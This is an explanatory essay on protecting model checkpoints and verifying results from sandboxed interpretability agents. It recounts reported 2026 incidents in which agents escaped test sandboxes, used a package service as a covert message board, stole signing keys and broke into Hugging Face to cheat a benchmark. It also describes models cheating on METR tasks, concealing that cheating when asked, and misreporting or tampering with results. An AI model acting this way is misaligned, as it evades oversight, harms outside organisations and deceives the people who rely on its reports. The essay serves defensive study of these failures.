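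In the tutorial *Checkpoint Diffing*, an agent compares two versions of Google's Gemini. The tutorial passes three secrets into the sandbox as environment variables, which any code running there can normally read. Two are keys for commercial model services, and the third, HF_TOKEN, is a Hugging Face token. The tutorial doesn't mention whether this token should have read or write permission, so whoever creates it decides. With a read-only token, an agent could at worst download or leak restricted models, but with write permission it could change any model the account can change.

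Seer needs the Hugging Face token only for models that require the owner's approval. A controller could download those models in advance and leave the token out. The other two keys are harder to remove, because the experiment has to send prompts to Gemini while it runs. A small program outside the sandbox could add the keys to each request and refuse connections to any other address.

The same tutorial copies a code repository into the sandbox from its web address without specifying a version, so the code could change between runs. Specifying an exact version would prevent this and make the experiment easier to repeat.

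None of this shows that Seer is unsafe for its intended use, which is mostly research on public models. But the same settings would be dangerous if a production server loaded its weights from that volume.

### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

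The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They exploited flaws in this service to get online and also used it as an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating the attack there over several days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
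|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for others on the package service |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| July 4–5 | The service fails, and responders find that someone has gained administrator access |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
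| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who caused it |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it begins containing them |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* that the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems and connected 181 devices to its internal network.

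Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation", according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had inferred that the site might host the benchmark's solutions, and they do not seem to have wanted to change any models. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An interpretability agent stuck on an impossible experiment could have a similar reason to look beyond its sandbox.

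### What happened inside OpenAI

The activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure more closely resembles the risk to a production checkpoint. From July 9, agents replaced a trusted container image (a package of software that a test machine runs) in a shared cache with their own version, under the original name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded the replacement. The same kind of substitution could work on a cached model checkpoint if servers requested it by name and didn't check its hash.

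On July 13, agents stole the package service's signing key and used it to create administrator credentials. They or other agents left copies of the key material in a part of the cache that anyone on the network could read. Six days later, during a separate test, agents from a different internal model found the key material and regained administrator access. Ending the first test had not removed it from the cache, and destroying a disposable instance would likewise not remove anything its agents had left outside that instance.

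The agents in the later test then gained full control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored passwords and keys, including credentials for security monitoring software. A laboratory that keeps its model-signing key in such a service could lose the protection of signed checkpoints if agents read the key.

OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on the function and availability of its products. Its technical report does not mention checking whether the company's stored weights had changed. Nothing in the report suggests that agents altered any weights, but comparing the weights with signed hashes would have been a more direct test.

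### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the research model and its relatives to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. It also removed the package service from the research environment. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises further controls on access to model weights in general.

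OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions. It is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. It estimates that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The monitor would have helped only if people had acted on the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to respond to them. On June 27, for example, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.

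OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls, and their independence matters. Suppose three controls each fail to stop 1% of attempts. If their failures are unrelated, only 0.01³, or one attempt in a million, gets past all three. But if one administrator account can switch off all three, an agent that takes over that account can disable them all. Even the one-in-a-million figure is optimistic, since agents look for weak points and share what they find.

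### How far does Hugging Face's finding reach?

After the intrusion, Hugging Face "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site), according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company described its container images and published packages as "verified clean".

The second finding is stronger because it rests on a reported successful check, whereas the first rests only on a search that found nothing. The disclosure does not explain how the company checked either group. It appeared on July 16, while Hugging Face was still working out whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data.

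Checking the software was important because the agents had altered a private code repository and proposed adding their change to the main version. According to OpenAI, the change never reached the main code, a release or a production system.

Hugging Face's later investigation found that the only customer content the agents accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that customer models were not affected. Thubron's more cautious summary, that there was no evidence public models were altered, is safer to rely on.

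The value of an unsuccessful search depends on how likely it was to find tampering. If the chance of tampering beforehand was *p*, and the search would detect it with probability *d*, the chance that remains after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the chance of tampering were, say, 1% before a search, a search that finds nothing would reduce it to about 0.1% if it detects 90% of tampering, but only to about 0.5% if it detects half. Comparing a checkpoint with a trusted hash detects almost all tampering with that file (*d* is almost 1), so it can settle whether that one file was changed.

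Hugging Face couldn't check for tampering as easily, because its users often change their own models, so a new hash might mean tampering or an ordinary update. The agents also held credentials with write access for 14 users, and a change made with those credentials would look like the user's own. Neither company reports that agents altered those users' models, but a thorough check would require asking the owners about recent changes as well as examining the files.

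The records may be incomplete too. The timeline covers the actions that Hugging Face was "able to recover", according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. It begins on July 9, but agents had been active on the site earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence of two hijacked accounts and probing from May 13. The researchers who examined this activity saw no evidence that it led to a breach, but it seemed to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August. Early accounts of such incidents can therefore be incomplete.

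Cleaning up was expensive even without a known altered model. According to SANS's *SEC536*, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

### Other failures in 2026

Some agents reached real systems because people had misconfigured the tests. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during such tests, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Disposable copies would not have contained the package, because deleting a sandbox does not remove what a model has already published on a public site.

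The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). An agent can break a rule without leaving its sandbox, so this figure is not an escape rate. It also doesn't apply directly to interpretability work, where the tasks and tools are different. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI considers the incidents involving the institute separate from the July intrusion.

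A laboratory can catch some configuration mistakes by testing the isolation before each batch of experiments. A harmless program inside an instance can try to create a file in the base folder, contact an outside address and find credentials. If any attempt succeeds, the controller should not start the agent. The test only covers the mistakes its designers thought of, and it won't find unknown flaws in the sandbox.

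### Which failures can copy-on-write limit?

Copy-on-write limits the damage from mistakes inside a working instance, such as overwriting or deleting files, but leftover changes can still affect later measurements in the same process.

Copy-on-write gives little protection once the agent gets outside its isolated environment. With a production credential, the agent can write to the original directly. If it takes over the host, it can turn off copy-on-write, because the host's kernel is what keeps the base read-only. The storage server therefore has to block writes to the base too. It should run on a different machine, under an account that nothing on the host can use, and offer the host no way to write to the base.

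Production needs its own storage and caches that neither agents nor research administrators can change, and the release service needs its own account. These measures protect the checkpoint even if an agent escapes its instance, but they can't stop it from copying weights or attacking someone else's systems.

If a laboratory has to choose what to build first, it should start with separate storage and accounts. It can add copy-on-write later, when full copies become too expensive to store.

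## Are findings from a disposable copy reliable?

Findings from a disposable copy are not reliable by default, because an agent can alter the copy, by mistake or on purpose, and report a measurement that isn't true of the original. The report remains after the controller deletes the altered copy, which was the best evidence of what went wrong.

### An ablation left in place

Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, can each supply the answer to a question, so that either can stand in for the other. An agent measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. On the original, it would get these invented results:

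| Parts switched off | Preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| A | 3.8 |
| B | 3.7 |
| A and B | 0.5 |

The agent switches off A, records 3.8, and goes on to B without switching A back on. It now measures 0.5 with both off, compares this with the original 4.0, and reports that B accounts for 88% of the preference. This is wrong, because switching off B alone lowers the preference by less than 8%, but the code ran without an error and the agent reported the number it saw.

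A leftover ablation hook can cause this mistake. In TransformerLens, a library for interpretability experiments, a hook marked as permanent survives even the ordinary reset, according to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* warns that if an agent attaches a corrected version of a faulty hook, the faulty one keeps running too.

An agent could also do this deliberately, for example by editing the copy until the part it had predicted to be important really was. Tests have found little deliberate research sabotage without prompting, so honest mistakes are probably more common.

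### How agents' reports go wrong

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used an automated checker to rerun 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. A project failed if any of three checks found a fault, and most failures were execution problems such as missing packages, so the result doesn't mean that 90% of the findings were false.

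Some of the faults did affect results. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The results differed because the agent had used only the first 20 examples, which it did not disclose. Another agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task), although the circuit scored −4.2% on the agent's own test.

Agents also attach real numbers to the wrong experiment. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in physics, chemistry and related fields, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers from 18 of these papers back to the agents' files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the files but belonged to another run, model or statistic. Searching the files for a reported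 number is therefore a poor check. It accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

The failure rate depends partly on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, the official AI judge passed 6 and a second one passed 12. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides some counter-evidence, as it found no misrepresented results in the final papers of its two case studies. Subordinate agents had misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case.

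When a laboratory runs hundreds of disposable instances, results from different runs can easily be mixed up. The controller can reduce this risk by stamping each result file with a run number and requiring the report to cite that number.

### Good scores without real analysis

In March 2026, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested an agent on questions with known answers and found that a good score can be misleading evidence of reliability (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*).

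In one study, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to explain what each component does in six circuits that researchers had already analysed. One circuit lets GPT-2 Small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent could see which words a component attends to, translate activations into likely next words, and patch activations from one prompt into another. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It needed an average of 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

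A second model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's explanations to the closest human explanation for that circuit. The main score was the share of components it matched correctly, and the researchers also compared the agent's groups with the human ones. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but this result has several weaknesses.

- **The score ignores the quality of the research.** Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and had to explain them in one pass, with no experiments of its own.
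- **The agent may remember the answer.** Asked about the Mary and John circuit without any experiments, Claude listed its components and their roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis.
- **Guessing can work.** Claude could infer a plausible mechanism for some other circuits from the task alone. The circuits have only two to seven groups of components, and with two groups a random match is right half the time.
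- **The human answer may be wrong.** Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous word. Across 150 other texts, the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

To find out whether Claude used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy on the Mary and John circuit barely changed until the noise level α exceeded 0.7, then fell sharply. If Claude had relied only on memory, the noise would not have lowered its accuracy. At lower noise levels, it may have recovered the pattern from the damaged data or filled the gaps from memory, and the test can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

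Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. By this measure, the agent's groups of heads were better than random on average but worse than the experts' groups in all five circuits tested. Because the test edits weights, a laboratory could run it on disposable instances. The laboratory could also test agents on models with unpublished planted behaviour, so that the agents couldn't answer from memory.

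### Cheating on measured tasks

Some agents also break the rules to get a better score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

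| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

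METR's result shows that a capable agent may reach a high score by a forbidden route, and that the score alone won't reveal it. It doesn't show that the agent would alter a model copy to support a finding. METR's tasks had hidden tests and expected answers to exploit, whereas an open-ended interpretability experiment usually has neither. The situation is more like METR's when a laboratory scores agents automatically, for instance on how well their explanations predict activations. Even then, the laboratory couldn't use METR's result to estimate how often its own agents would cheat.

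Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a dependable check. UK AISI found that every model it had tested for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

### Repeating the experiment on a fresh instance

Disposable copies make a better check cheap. The laboratory already has a verified base, a way to start clean instances and a record of what the agent did, so the controller can repeat an experiment without the agent:

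1. It starts a fresh instance from the base.
2. It runs the recorded code for one result, with the same data and random seeds. The agent's notebook, saved variables and report stay outside.
3. It compares the new numbers with the reported ones, using a tolerance that the laboratory set in advance.
4. It sends any mismatch to a person, who looks for the cause.

The controller should repeat the experiment, not the agent's whole investigation. *Infinity Machine* (2026) notes that rerunning a session of its own research agents produces different proposals, but anyone can recheck a saved result.

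Each result also needs a recipe that works on its own. If the controller replayed the whole notebook from the earlier example, it would leave A switched off while ablating B and get 0.5 again, which would seem to confirm the false result. Running only the ablation of B on a fresh instance gives 3.7 and exposes the mistake.

A fixed program, rather than an agent, should repeat the experiments. Bai and colleagues used an agent, which sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check or silently altered the code it was supposed to copy, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts nearly stopped the edits, but read-only files are a stronger safeguard.

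The tolerance has to allow for rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that for one such model, Mixtral, errors in the raw output scores relative to the standard software had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The gap between 0.5 and 3.7 is 1,600 times as large. A laboratory can find a suitable tolerance by running the same recipe on several fresh instances and measuring how much the numbers vary.

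The controller must also compare probabilities, or the difference between two scores at the same position, rather than raw scores. When TransformerLens loads a model, it can shift the output weights so that every raw score at a given position changes by the same amount. According to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, this leaves the log probabilities unchanged. Comparing raw scores from two differently loaded copies would therefore raise a false alarm.

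### How many results to repeat

A laboratory can repeat a random sample of results instead of all of them. If a share *f* of the results is false and the controller repeats *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false result is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 5% false results and 59 repeats, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. If each experiment takes half an hour on two GPUs, the 59 repeats use 59 GPU-hours. Rarer errors require more repeats for the same 95% chance:

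| Share of results that are false | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation makes several assumptions.

- **The draw is random and comes after the agents have submitted their results.** If an agent can predict which results the controller will repeat, it can be careful with only those.
- **The controller draws individual results, not whole sessions.** One forgotten ablation can spoil everything that follows it in a session, so 59 results from three sessions reveal little about the others.
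- **Repeating a false result always exposes it.** If it exposes only half of them, the laboratory needs 119 repeats instead of 59.
- **The pool of results is large.** In a small pool the odds are slightly better. With 10 false results among 200, 59 different draws find at least one about 97% of the time.

Repeating a small sample of results leaves most of the false ones undetected. If 50 of 1,000 results are false, repeating a sample of 59 results would catch about three false ones on average and miss about 47. If all 59 repeats match, the laboratory has good evidence that fewer than 5% of its results contain errors of the kind that repetition exposes, but it still doesn't know whether a particular result is true. Any result that will influence a decision about a production model therefore needs its own repeat.

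The chance of finding a false result depends more on how many results people check than on the percentage they check. Barez and colleagues suggested that people check a random sample of an agent's explanations, such as 5%. If 5% of results are false, checking 5% of 1,000 results means 50 checks and a 92% chance of finding at least one false result. Checking 5% of 100 results means five checks and a 23% chance.

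### What repetition misses

If the recorded code is misleading, rerunning it gives the same misleading number. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a script reran the code behind every report and got an identical report each time, but the project's own auditors still had 108 serious unresolved findings in 69 papers, 14 of which could change the estimates. The agents' drafts in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also reproduced, but their main faults were in interpretation. In one draft, control tests with scrambled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, and the abstract presented the effect without mentioning this.

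Selectively reported results are especially hard to catch by repeating an experiment. If an agent tests 20 components that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking important by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent reports only that one, repeating its experiment with the same data and seeds reproduces the fluke. A log of all attempts, which the provenance record should contain, would show the other 19. The controller can also repeat the experiment on new prompts that the agent didn't choose, where a fluke would usually disappear.

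The measurement method can be faulty too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, documents six ways in which interpretability measurements return a plausible number instead of an error. For example, a researcher may test whether the model uses some information at a layer where the answer is already determined. All six come from one research programme and four models, so nobody knows how common they are elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson recommends first trying each method on cases where the effect is known to exist.

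Control tests, where no special effect should appear, are also useful. In one project that Bai and colleagues checked, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The controller could run this comparison automatically for every ablation, since the only additional requirements are another fresh instance and a random list of components.

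A dishonest agent could also put an undeclared weight edit in the recipe, so that every fresh instance gets the same edit. The controller can catch this by hashing the weights in memory after loading and again after the run. If the hashes differ and the recipe declares no edit, the result applies to an altered model rather than the base.
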